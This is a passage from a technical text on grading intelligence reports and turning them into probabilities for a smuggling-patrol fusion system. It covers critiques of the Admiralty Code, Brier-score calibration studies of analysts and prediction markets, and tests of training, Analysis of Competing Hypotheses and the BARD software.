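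Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study how intelligence agencies evaluate information, criticise the code's vague boundaries. "Most of the time" could mean 60% or 95%. C and D both describe a source who has provided valid information in the past, and differ only in whether the officer has "doubt" or "significant doubt". When there is no other information on the subject, an officer should give a possible but unconfirmed report the number 4, "doubtfully true", so the first warning of a new smuggling route could get a poor grade only because there are no earlier reports to compare it with.

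Irwin and Mandel also object that users tend to link the two ratings. The evidence goes back to 1968, when Baker, McKendry and Mace collected 695 ratings from US Army field exercises. Icard reports that 87% of these ratings paired a letter with the matching number, such as A with 1 or B with 2. B2 made up 75% of the ratings, and officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

These figures don't prove that officers misused the code, because good sources tend to give good information and we would expect some link between the ratings even if officers judged each one separately. In 1975, Samet asked 37 officers how probable each credibility rating was for a given reliability rating, and the reverse. For 27 of them, one rating strongly affected the other. This too may be a sensible belief about sources, but it means that a system must not treat the letter and the number as independent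 evidence.

Samet also asked the officers how probable it was that a report was true for each combination of ratings from A1 to E5. For 35 of the 37 officers, the number (credibility) had about three times as much influence as the letter (reliability). Unfortunately, the number may be the less dependable of the two. In the ratings Baker and his colleagues studied, officers disagreed with the instructor's answer about 49% of the time on credibility and 15% on reliability, although the instructor could also have been wrong.

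Irwin and Mandel's last criticism is that the code treats a source's reliability as fixed across topics. The patrol's fisherman may be very good at recognising boats from his own harbour but bad at guessing what is in their crates. An officer who gives him a B for his reports on boats will overrate what he says about the crates.

Software should treat F and 6 as missing values, because they mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement. They come at the end of their scales, so a programmer might mistake them for the worst grades. Mandel and colleagues found that professionals gave them probabilities between those of the good and bad grades, as if they meant "average".

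### Keeping the code or replacing it

The main argument for keeping the code is that everyone already uses it. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, explains that the Admiralty wanted a uniform system to compare reports of the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. Icard, who wants to change the procedure, agrees that source reliability and information credibility are both relevant and that the scale allows fine distinctions. A rough grade from the officer who met the informant is also better than none, because that officer may be the only person who knows why the informant seemed nervous.

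Replacing a grading scale also creates a problem, because old reports keep their old grades. British police now grade intelligence on the 3x5x2 scale, but the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* still refers officers to guidance for material graded on the earlier 5x5x5 scale. A fusion system with a long archive would need a conversion for each scale.

Some reformers would replace the verbal grades with numerical probabilities. Samet recommended a single credibility scale, in which the source's reliability is one of the things the officer considers. Icard develops this idea into a formal logic. The rating's number sets the message's starting credibility, and its letter then adjusts it. The messages are then ranked from best to worst. Icard argues that this fits the way officers already think.

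Officers give the number more influence than the letter, but that doesn't show they are right to do so. Even if this suits human readers, a fusion system should do the opposite. The letter describes the source's record, which the system can't work out from the current case. The number largely describes how well the report agrees with other evidence, which the system is built to calculate. A designer should therefore give priority to a better version of the letter, with a separate record for each topic.

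### One B2 report in software

Suppose an informant says that a vessel is smuggling, and an officer grades the report B2. The system has already used the radar cue, which puts the odds of smuggling at 1. It now needs a likelihood ratio for the informant's report, which the grade doesn't provide. To estimate one, the designer must find out how often such reports have been right, how common smuggling was among the vessels in those reports, and whether the officer had already counted the radar cue when choosing the 2.

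Suppose 80% of past B2 reports of smuggling proved correct. This 80% is a posterior, like the analyst's 0.7 in the previous section, so to get the likelihood ratio the designer must divide its odds of 4 by the prior odds in the archive, rather than use 4 directly.

| Smugglers among all vessels in the archive | Likelihood ratio of a B2 report | Patrol's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4/0.25 = 16 | 0.94 |
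| 50% | 4/1 = 4 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 4/4 = 1 | 0.50 |

Reports with the same grade and success rate can be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on the base rate, which is the share of all vessels that were smuggling. In the last row, the base rate was four in five, so the reports were right no more often than accusations against every vessel would have been. Finding the base rate requires an archive that includes vessels nobody reported.

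The officer may also have raised the report from B3 to B2 because it agreed with the radar cue. The system would then count the radar evidence twice, as it can with an analyst's conclusion. The risk is greater with a rating of 1, which requires confirmation by other sources whose reports may also be in the system. The officer should list the evidence behind the number or grade the report before seeing the radar.

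### From a grade to a likelihood ratio

The simplest conversion is a fixed lookup table in which B2 means, say, 4. It can be used from the first day, treats every B2 report alike, and is short enough for an auditor to read in a minute. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and a wrong one affects every report with that grade. If the patrol's officers used B2 as often as officers did in the 1968 exercises, a wrong number for B2 would distort three-quarters of the reports.

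A range shows the designer's uncertainty better than a single number does. If B2 means anything from 2 to 8, the patrol's probability after the informant's report is between 0.67 and 0.89. A patrol that boards at 0.6 can go ahead, because both ends of the range are above that threshold. One that boards at 0.75 should look for more evidence, because its threshold falls inside the range.

Ranges become less useful as reports accumulate. Suppose a second B2 source says that the vessel is honest, and that report is given a range from 1/8 to 1/2. Multiplying the extremes puts the probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. That range is too wide if both reports have the same unknown strength. If a B2 accusation is worth 3 and a B2 denial is worth 1/3, they cancel and the probability stays at 0.5, as it does for any other value in the range. The software should try each possible value of B2 on all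 the reports together, instead of combining the extremes of each report's range.

The designer can also estimate the table from past outcomes. Suppose the patrol has searched 300 vessels and found 100 smugglers. In reports graded B2, informants had accused 40 of the smugglers and 20 of the 200 honest vessels. The likelihood ratio for a B2 accusation is then (40/100)/(20/200) = 4. Because the accusation rate is calculated separately for smugglers and honest vessels, the ratio doesn't depend on the share of smugglers among the vessels searched. The simple success rate, 40 correct reports out of 60, does depend on that share and would have given odds of only 2. The estimate still depends on how the patrol chose which vessels to search and on whether officers grade new reports as they graded the old ones.

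This works well for common grades and badly for rare ones. If informants had accused four smugglers and one honest vessel in C3 reports, the ratio would be 8, but one more false accusation would halve it to 4. In the 1968 exercises, the 177 ratings other than B2 were spread over 14 combinations, an average of about 13 each. An archive of that size could support an estimate for B2 but for few, if any, other grades. The designer can merge neighbouring grades, or start each rare grade at a ratio close to 1 and adjust it as outcomes come in.

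Even in a large archive, the grade B2 will do little to separate good informants from bad ones if three-quarters of all reports receive it, because the ratio for B2 will be close to the ratio for reports in general. Once the patrol has enough cases, it would probably learn more by sorting them by informant and topic. This requires a record of the informant's identity (under a protected code), the exact claim and the eventual outcome, as well as the two symbols.

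## Checking how accurate analysts' probabilities are

The patrol cannot tell from a single vessel whether an analyst's probability of 0.9 was accurate. Even if the vessel turns out to be honest, 0.9 may have been a sensible figure, because one in ten of the vessels given 0.9 should be honest. To check the analyst's probabilities, the patrol needs a set of reports with known outcomes and a rule for scoring them.

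### The Brier score

The usual rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 to evaluate weather forecasts. For each report, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average of these squares:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is the outcome and N is the number of reports. A perfect score is 0, and an analyst who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who writes 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

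Suppose an analyst gives probabilities for ten vessels and the patrol then searches them all.

| Stated probability | Vessels | Smugglers | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |

The squared errors add up to 2.45, so the Brier score is 0.245. The two honest vessels that the analyst put at 0.9 account for 1.62 of the total, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

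The first four columns are a calibration table. This analyst is well calibrated at 0.2 and overconfident at 0.9. The same columns split the Brier score into three parts:

B = outcome variability − discrimination + calibration error

- Outcome variability depends only on how often the event happens. Four of the ten vessels were smuggling, so it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is also the score of someone who writes 0.4 for every vessel.
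- Discrimination measures how far the observed frequency in each group lies from the overall frequency. It is (5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² + 5 × (0.6 − 0.4)²)/10 = 0.04. More is better, which is why the formula subtracts it.
- Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies. It is (5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² + 5 × (0.9 − 0.6)²)/10 = 0.045.

The three parts give 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.245. The analyst therefore did slightly worse than someone who knew only that four vessels in ten were smuggling. But the reports do contain information. If the system had treated each 0.9 as 0.6, the calibration error would have disappeared and the score would have been 0.20.

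An auditor who looks only at the total Brier score can make a bad choice. In the first section, Anna put all 100 vessels at 20%, while Ben put the 20 smugglers at 90% and the rest at 60%. Anna's score is better (0.16 against Ben's 0.29, where lower is better), although only Ben can tell smugglers from honest vessels. Splitting the score shows this difference. Anna's discrimination is 0 and Ben's is 0.16, the highest possible when 20% of the vessels are smugglers.

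### Why honest answers score best

Suppose an analyst believes the chance of smuggling is 0.7. If they report a probability f, their expected score is 0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f². Reporting 0.7 gives 0.21, a cautious 0.5 gives 0.25 and a bold 1 gives 0.30.

If an analyst believes the probability is p and writes f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Only the second term depends on f, and it is zero only when f equals p, so the analyst minimizes the expected score by writing p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

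Absolute error, the distance between probability and outcome, does not have this property. The same analyst should expect an error of 0.42 from writing 0.7 and only 0.30 from writing 1. If the patrol scored its analysts this way, it would teach them to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule encourages honest reporting only if the analyst cares more about the score than about other consequences. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that the Brier score treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad, while people usually get more blame for missing a big event. An analyst whose commander forgives false alarms but not missed smugglers has a reason to write 0.8 when they believe 0.6. The patrol should account for the harm of a miss by lowering the probability at which it boards, so that the analyst has no need to inflate the estimate.

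### What Canadian forecasts showed

Most intelligence organisations do not routinely track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). *Assessing estimative accuracy* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) noted that American agencies complained of getting too little credit but did not measure their performance in a way that would show how much they deserved.

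In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts recorded their probabilities on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 in internal versions of their reports, but the finished reports omitted the numbers. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the unit judged the outcomes.

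The analysts did very well, with about 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 0.5. The area under the ROC curve was also about 0.94, which means that if we picked at random one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts would have given the higher probability to the one that happened about 94% of the time. The Brier score was 0.074, which is the outcome variability (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (discrimination divided by outcome variability).

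Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts rated as likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions more important to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their figures to managers and sceptical officials.

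A much larger survey found the opposite error. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials and found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that when the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time. The second row of the ten-vessel table uses the same figures.

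Friedman's officials were students at military colleges who answered a survey about current and future events. The Canadians wrote about regions they specialised in, and a manager reviewed each forecast, often after other experts had commented. Their scores therefore reflect the organisation as much as the 15 individuals. The patrol can't assume that its own analyst resembles either group, so it should find out whether the analyst is overconfident or underconfident before trying to correct the error. Telling the Canadians to be less confident, for example, would have made their forecasts worse. Mandel and Tetlock warn in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that analysts' training draws attention to overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence.

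Tetlock and Mellers suspected that the Canadian questions were simply easy. More than half of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means that the analysts were nearly certain and right. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to sort the forecasts into easier and harder ones, but the experts did this after the events, when any outcome can look predictable. Also, 96% of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead.

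Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the good scores. For example, the reports' key judgements scored as well as forecasts in general. This shows that the analysts did well on more than trivial points, but important questions can be easy too. A better test would give the same questions to people outside the unit.

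### American reports and a prediction market

American intelligence reports usually express probabilities in words, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from them directly. In 2012, Paul Lehner and three colleagues proposed asking experienced analysts to read a report and state the probability it implied for a particular event. They tried the method on ten unclassified products, including the declassified key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates. They found reasonable calibration, with events happening more often when the language was stronger.

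Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, applied a similar method to more sensitive material. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that several agencies had agreed on, and turned them into questions such as whether two groups would have a lethal clash before a given date. The questions went to a prediction market open only to the intelligence community, where members traded points and the price served as the group's probability. Five experienced analysts also served as readers. For each question, a reader gave a personal probability, read the report, gave the probability it implied, and then updated the personal one. Most questions had two or three readers, and 16 had only one.

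The market was more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports. Later information does not seem to explain the gap, because the market's advantage was smallest on the questions it received longest after the reports came out, when its traders had the most news that the reports lacked.

The calibration table is less flattering to both.

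| Stated probability | Questions (reports) | Share that happened | Questions (market) | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened, far fewer than either source's probabilities implied. The calibration error was 0.097 for the reports and 0.047 for the market, compared with 0.016 for the Canadian analysts. The table implies that the reports explained about 15% of the variation in outcomes and the market about 35%.

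Giving every question a probability of 0 would have produced a mean absolute error of 0.18, much better than the market's, partly because absolute error rewards false certainty. But giving every question the base rate of 0.18 would also have beaten the market on Brier score, with about 0.15 against the market's 0.19, although nobody knew the base rate in advance. A designer who saw only that the market had won might not notice that its raw prices were a poor input to a fusion system.

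### Mandel's objection and what survives it

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...*, argued that Stastny and Lehner had mostly measured the judgment of their five readers. The readers wrote down their own probabilities just before they were asked what the report implied, and it is hard to set aside a number one has just produced. The two sets of probabilities correlated at 0.52. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also seemed to attribute more accurate forecasts to the reports.

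Mandel also compared the readers' own forecasts with the market.

| Source of the probability | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reader's own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Reader's own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |

Before reading the reports, individual readers were about as accurate as the market. Afterward, they were slightly more accurate than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant.

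In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two forecasts of the same events should correlate even if neither influenced the other. If you guess Toronto's temperature for each month and then copy the figures from a weather website, both lists will show July as warmer than January. To separate this effect from bias, they compared each reader's inferred probabilities with the personal probabilities of other readers, which could not have influenced that reader's inferences. On average, inferred probabilities had a correlation of 0.43 with the reader's own personal probabilities and 0.26 with those of other readers. The difference between the squared correlations suggests that readers' own beliefs account for roughly 12% of the variation in what they inferred.

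This is a good answer to the concern raised by the correlation of 0.52. It also weakens Mandel's point about the more accurate readers, because the five readers did not all answer the same questions, and one with hard questions would do badly on both their own and their inferred probabilities. But 12% is a rough average from five people. The correlation between a reader's own and inferred probabilities was 0.73 for one reader and 0.15 for another, so some may have kept their own views out of their inferences much better than others.

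Whichever side of the dispute is right, people who had to extract a probability from these reports got a less accurate number than the market's. Lehner and Stastny say they set out to measure this, since readers can act only on what they understand from a report. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the inferred probabilities differed by at least 50 percentage points. A fusion system could do little with such a report, whatever the analysts who wrote it believed.

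Nobody asked the analysts who wrote the reports for their probabilities, so the study does not show that they were worse forecasters than the market. Single analysts working alone did as well as the market, so the study is also not good evidence for the wisdom of crowds. The lesson for the patrol is to get the probability from the analyst who wrote the report. If that is impossible, the person who converts the report's wording into a probability should do it before forming a view of the case, and the system should record who did it.

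### How far skill differs between people

A designer who plans to keep a separate record for each analyst needs to know whether some analysts are more skilled than others and whether those differences last. If good scores were mostly luck, last year's record would be of little use this year.

The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored in the 2010s by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. Several university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Tetlock and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 of its forecasts, made over two years by 743 people on 199 events. Some people forecast better than others, and their skill was surprisingly consistent over time.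 Better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that the forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy over three years. The tournaments also gave a practical reason to record probabilities as numbers. In *Value of precision*, Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 tournament forecasts to match the categories of verbal scales, which made the forecasts less accurate.

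These results predate today's AI forecasters, but they still show that some people can repeatedly give well-calibrated probabilities. They are weaker evidence about ordinary analysts, because the participants were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population, and they learned how their forecasts had turned out, which analysts often don't. Among the Canadian analysts, seniors had better discrimination than juniors (0.951 versus 0.909 on the ROC measure). The difference is real but small, and a designer who used rank in place of an analyst's personal record would lose most of the information in that record.

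### From a study to a live fusion system

A good Brier score may mean only that the questions were easy. If one vessel in 50 is smuggling, someone who writes 0.02 for every vessel scores about 0.02, which is far better than the Canadian analysts' 0.074 and requires no knowledge of the vessels. Comparing the score with the outcome variability reveals this strategy, but it doesn't reveal questions whose answers are obvious. The Canadian outcomes were quite evenly divided, so their variability doesn't show whether the questions were hard. To see how much the first analyst adds, the patrol should score the radar alone, or a second analyst, on the same vessels.

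Many reports never get a score at all. About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts that had numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too vague. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, started with 248 reports from trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces and could score only 105. Of the rest, 92 contained no prediction and 30 concerned events whose deadline had not yet passed. The Brier score for the remaining reports was 0.185, and events that the trainees called an even chance happened only 28% of the time. (The published parts of that score don't add up to 0.185, so its split is unreliable.)

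The patrol has a worse problem, because its own decisions determine which outcomes it learns. Suppose it had boarded only the five vessels that the analyst put at 0.9. It would have discovered the overconfidence but missed the smuggler among the five at 0.2, and it could not have measured discrimination. Searching a few low-rated vessels at random would fix this. Searchers should also record how thoroughly they looked, because a correct report will look wrong if they miss a well-hidden cargo. Even the two experts who judged the Canadian outcomes disagreed on five of the 50 forecasts they both examined.

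Scores can also look better if the analyst chooses what to answer. Traders in the prediction market picked their own questions, which analysts with assigned topics can't do. A proper scoring rule doesn't stop an analyst from skipping the hard vessels, so the system should log every request, including those the analyst declined, and decide before the outcome is known which reports will count. Mandel and Barnes tested how much their exclusions mattered. The Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090 when they included forecasts with unclear outcomes, and to 0.097 when they instead included vaguely worded forecasts and treated each as 0.5. Both are still good scores, and any organisation that publishes such a score should repeat the check.

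The largest gap is that all these studies tested political forecasts, usually made weeks or months ahead and often after discussion. The patrol's observer reports what a vessel is doing now, perhaps within seconds and in poor light. Skill at forecasting elections is weak evidence that someone can recognise a transfer of crates at three kilometres. The studies are more relevant to the analyst who reads the file and writes 0.7, but even that analyst may have two minutes and no manager to check the figure. The observer needs a separate test that measures hit and false-alarm rates in the conditions in which they work.

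### How many scored reports are enough

Suppose the patrol wants to know whether a new observer is right 70% or 80% of the time, for smugglers and honest vessels alike. After the radar cue, a "yes" from a 70% observer has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 and raises the probability of smuggling to only 0.70, compared with 0.80 for an 80% observer.

Twenty scored reports are far too few to tell the better observer from the worse one. The better observer would get 16 right on average, but the worse one has almost a one in four chance of getting 16 or more.

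About 200 reports are enough to tell the 70% observer from the 80% observer. On average the first gets 140 right and the second gets 160, and each count typically varies by about six. If the patrol sets the cutoff at 151, it will misclassify either observer about 5% of the time. This assumes the reports are independent, so ten reports on the same vessel don't count as ten separate reports.

The patrol must search more vessels if it needs the hit rate separately, because only smugglers count towards it. If one vessel in five is a smuggler, finding 200 smugglers takes about 1,000 searches. Comparing two observers whose accuracy is unknown takes nearly 300 reports from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It may take fewer if both observers watch the same vessels.

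The same arithmetic applies to calibration. To learn whether 70% or 80% of the vessels an analyst puts at 0.7 are smuggling, the patrol needs to search about 200 vessels at that level. The Canadian study had about 100 forecasts per analyst, spread over nine levels and more than six years. Together, the forecasts were plenty to show that the group was underconfident, but each analyst had made too few for a personal calibration table. A patrol that searches ten vessels a month would need 20 months to reach 200, and by then the analyst may have improved or left.

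## Correcting reports before they are combined: training, structured techniques and statistics

A patrol that finds its analyst overconfident or inconsistent can use training or a structured technique to try to change how the analyst thinks. It can instead use statistics to correct the analyst's numbers.

### Training people to count cases

Psychologists use the term "inverse fallacy" for confusing the probability of a report given smuggling with the probability of smuggling given the report. The patrol's observer says "yes" to 80% of smugglers, and someone making this mistake would conclude that a vessel with a "yes" has an 80% chance of being a smuggler. The usual remedy is to turn the percentages into counts and draw them as a tree. Of 1,000 vessels, 200 are smuggling and 800 are honest. The observer says "yes" to 160 vessels in each group, so without the radar cue a "yes" means a 50%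 chance of smuggling.

*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) tested this kind of training on 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. They spent about 15 minutes on eight problems, each about a stranger from one of two equally large groups. For each problem, they gave the probability that the stranger belonged to each group and then chose a group. In one problem, 42% of group A and 2% of group B had some attribute, and so did the stranger. The correct probabilities are 95% for A and 5% for B. Someone who committed the inverse fallacy would answer 42% and 2%, which sum to only 44%.

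The trainees then had a short tutorial that gave three worked examples and told them that the two probabilities must sum to 1. Afterwards they solved eight new problems of matching difficulty. The average sum rose from 0.91 to 0.99. Excluding three people who had mostly answered 50% for both groups, the share whose answers summed to 1 on every problem rose from 54% to 83%. The share who always chose the group they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%, although the tutorial had not mentioned choices. The weakest trainees improved most.

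Answers can sum to 1 and still be wrong, as 50% and 50% would be in the example. Mandel also measured how far each answer was from the correct one. This error fell too, mainly for the more probable group, where it had been larger.

The experiment had no control group, so practice may explain some of the gain. The second test came straight after the tutorial, so it could not show whether the gain lasts. But in experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer that Mandel reviews, people who learned a similar method in an hour or two did as well after five weeks or three months as they had just after training.

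A more serious limit for the patrol is that the two groups were always the same size, so the test could not show whether trainees would handle a base rate of one in five correctly. The problems also supplied every probability, and a fusion system that has those numbers can do the arithmetic itself. Training is therefore most useful for analysts who state conclusions and for the watch officer who reviews the system's figure.

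### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known structured techniques in intelligence work. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed it, and its supporters hope that it stops people from settling on a favourite explanation too early. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
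4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify what to watch for in future.

The fifth step ignores every positive rating. Suppose an analyst fills in this matrix for a vessel:

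| Evidence | Smuggling | Honest trade |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at sea without explanation | +2 | 0 |
| A second boat came alongside | +2 | 0 |
| Crates changed boats | +2 | 0 |
| Crew answered the radio at once | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | 0 |

ACH ranks honest trade as more likely. But if each of the first three observations is three times as probable from a smuggler as from an honest trader, and the last is half as probable, the combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 13.5 in favour of smuggling (assuming the observations are independent). An analyst could avoid the mistake by rating the first three as inconsistent with honest trade, but the method does not define "consistent", so another analyst might not rate them that way.

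The rule assumes that evidence can disprove a hypothesis but cannot confirm it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that this works for "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. But few pieces of evidence could refute "this vessel is smuggling" outright.

### Two tests of the technique

Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, into two equal groups. One group used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) just after being trained in it. The control group used whatever method they liked and had the training afterwards.

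The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 attributes, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They gave a probability for each tribe and rated how useful each attribute was. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, treating the attributes as independent within each tribe.

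| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Average distance from the correct probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with the true usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. ACH helped analysts recognise useful evidence but did not improve their probability estimates. The groups were small, so the study is weak evidence that ACH does harm. It is better evidence against a large benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy ran from 0.02 better with ACH to 0.11 worse.

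That test gave people exact and completely reliable information, which analysts seldom have. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates from an online panel to decide, in six cases, whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check with a conclusion such as "likely", and reports from two informants with Admiralty Code grades. Participants had already said what probabilities the words and grades meant to them, so the researchers could calculate the answer each person's own figures implied.

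ACH did not make people more coherent on any measure. In both groups, the probabilities people gave the two hypotheses added up to more than 1, and about a quarter of choices contradicted the person's own probabilities. When the same evidence appeared with the two hypotheses swapped, answers shifted by an average of 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

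Both groups were also very conservative. After the researchers adjusted each pair of answers to sum to 1, participants' answers were on average 0.13 from 0.5, while the calculated answers were 0.33 from it. Part of this gap may come from careless inputs. Nearly a third of participants had set at least one word or grade to 0% or 100%, and putting such figures into Bayes' theorem gives near certainty.

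The ACH users also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. A report they considered no better than a coin toss still moved their matrix scores about 30% as much as a perfectly reliable one. The researchers did not measure this in the control group, so ACH may not be the cause.

### What defenders say the technique is for

Heuer argued in 2005 that structured techniques may be imperfect but almost certainly do no harm and probably help. In the 2018 test, the ACH group's rankings of the hypotheses were not significantly better than the control group's. This comparison addresses the possible defence that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, so it is unfair to score it on exact probabilities.

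Another reply is that real cases are messier than experiments, with unclear hypotheses and far more evidence. This is true, and neither test establishes how ACH performs on a file that takes weeks to read. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on an easier task should work on a harder one. That is a reasonable guess, but a matrix might help most when there is too much evidence to remember.

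According to American guidance, the main purpose of ACH is to bring hypotheses and evidence into the open, and it also counters confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. But Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith in which ACH did not reduce this bias. A 2008 study found a reduction among non-analysts but none among analysts, though it had only 24 participants in four groups.

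Despite these results, the matrix could still serve as a record. A designer needs to know which evidence an analyst used, and a completed matrix lists it. The patrol could keep the matrix for that purpose and leave the inconsistency scores out of the fusion system.

### Building the model in a group

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is software in which people describe a problem and a computer does the calculation. Users build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what and tables give the probabilities. They work in small teams using a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously and alone, then see each other's work and revise their own.

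A network can handle patterns of reasoning that people find hard. If the patrol learns that an engine failure explains the stop at sea behind the radar cue, the stop is no longer evidence of smuggling, and the probability of smuggling should return from 0.5 to about 0.2 (assuming that smugglers' engines fail as often as anyone else's). People often don't lower their estimate enough.

In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), researchers randomly assigned 256 people to work alone or in one of 25 BARD teams of six to nine. The 58 people working alone used Google's office software and could attend lessons in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks, participants wrote reports on three problems, and markers gave points for correct probabilities and sound explanations. BARD teams scored higher on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. On average, teams earned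 41% of the available points and individuals earned 17%.

These effects are very large, but the experiment compared teams with individuals, so it cannot separate the benefit of the software from that of working together. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Desai and colleagues, 2020), people who used BARD alone earned 48% of the points, while a control group earned 32%. The software therefore seems to help even without a team. The two experiments differed in how participants were recruited and paid, so subtracting one effect from the other would not give the value of teamwork.

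About half the participants dropped out of the team experiment. BARD's developers ran it themselves because they expected an independent test by the programme's sponsor to lose too many volunteers to produce usable results, and that test did. BARD did well at combining known numbers, as the PIP design of the 1960s was supposed to. But the test problems gave participants the probabilities, so the experiment did not test whether users could estimate, for example, how often honest vessels stop at sea. For a patrol with two minutes to decide, BARD would be more useful for building the model in advance than for judging each vessel.

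### Making probabilities add up

Suppose an analyst puts the probability of smuggling at 0.7 and, when asked separately, the probability of no smuggling at 0.5. These sum to 1.2, so at least one is wrong. Coherence adjustment replaces them with the nearest pair that sums to 1. The excess is 0.2, and taking half of it from each number gives 0.6 and 0.4.

"Nearest" here means the smallest sum of squared changes. The adjustment subtracts (sum − 1)/n from each of the n probabilities, with an extra step if any result is negative. If the vessel is smuggling, the analyst's total squared error falls from 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If it is honest, the total falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The total squared error cannot rise, whichever hypothesis is true. The error on a single hypothesis can still rise, as it does here if the vessel is smuggling, because the adjustment lowers the probability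 of smuggling from 0.7 to 0.6.

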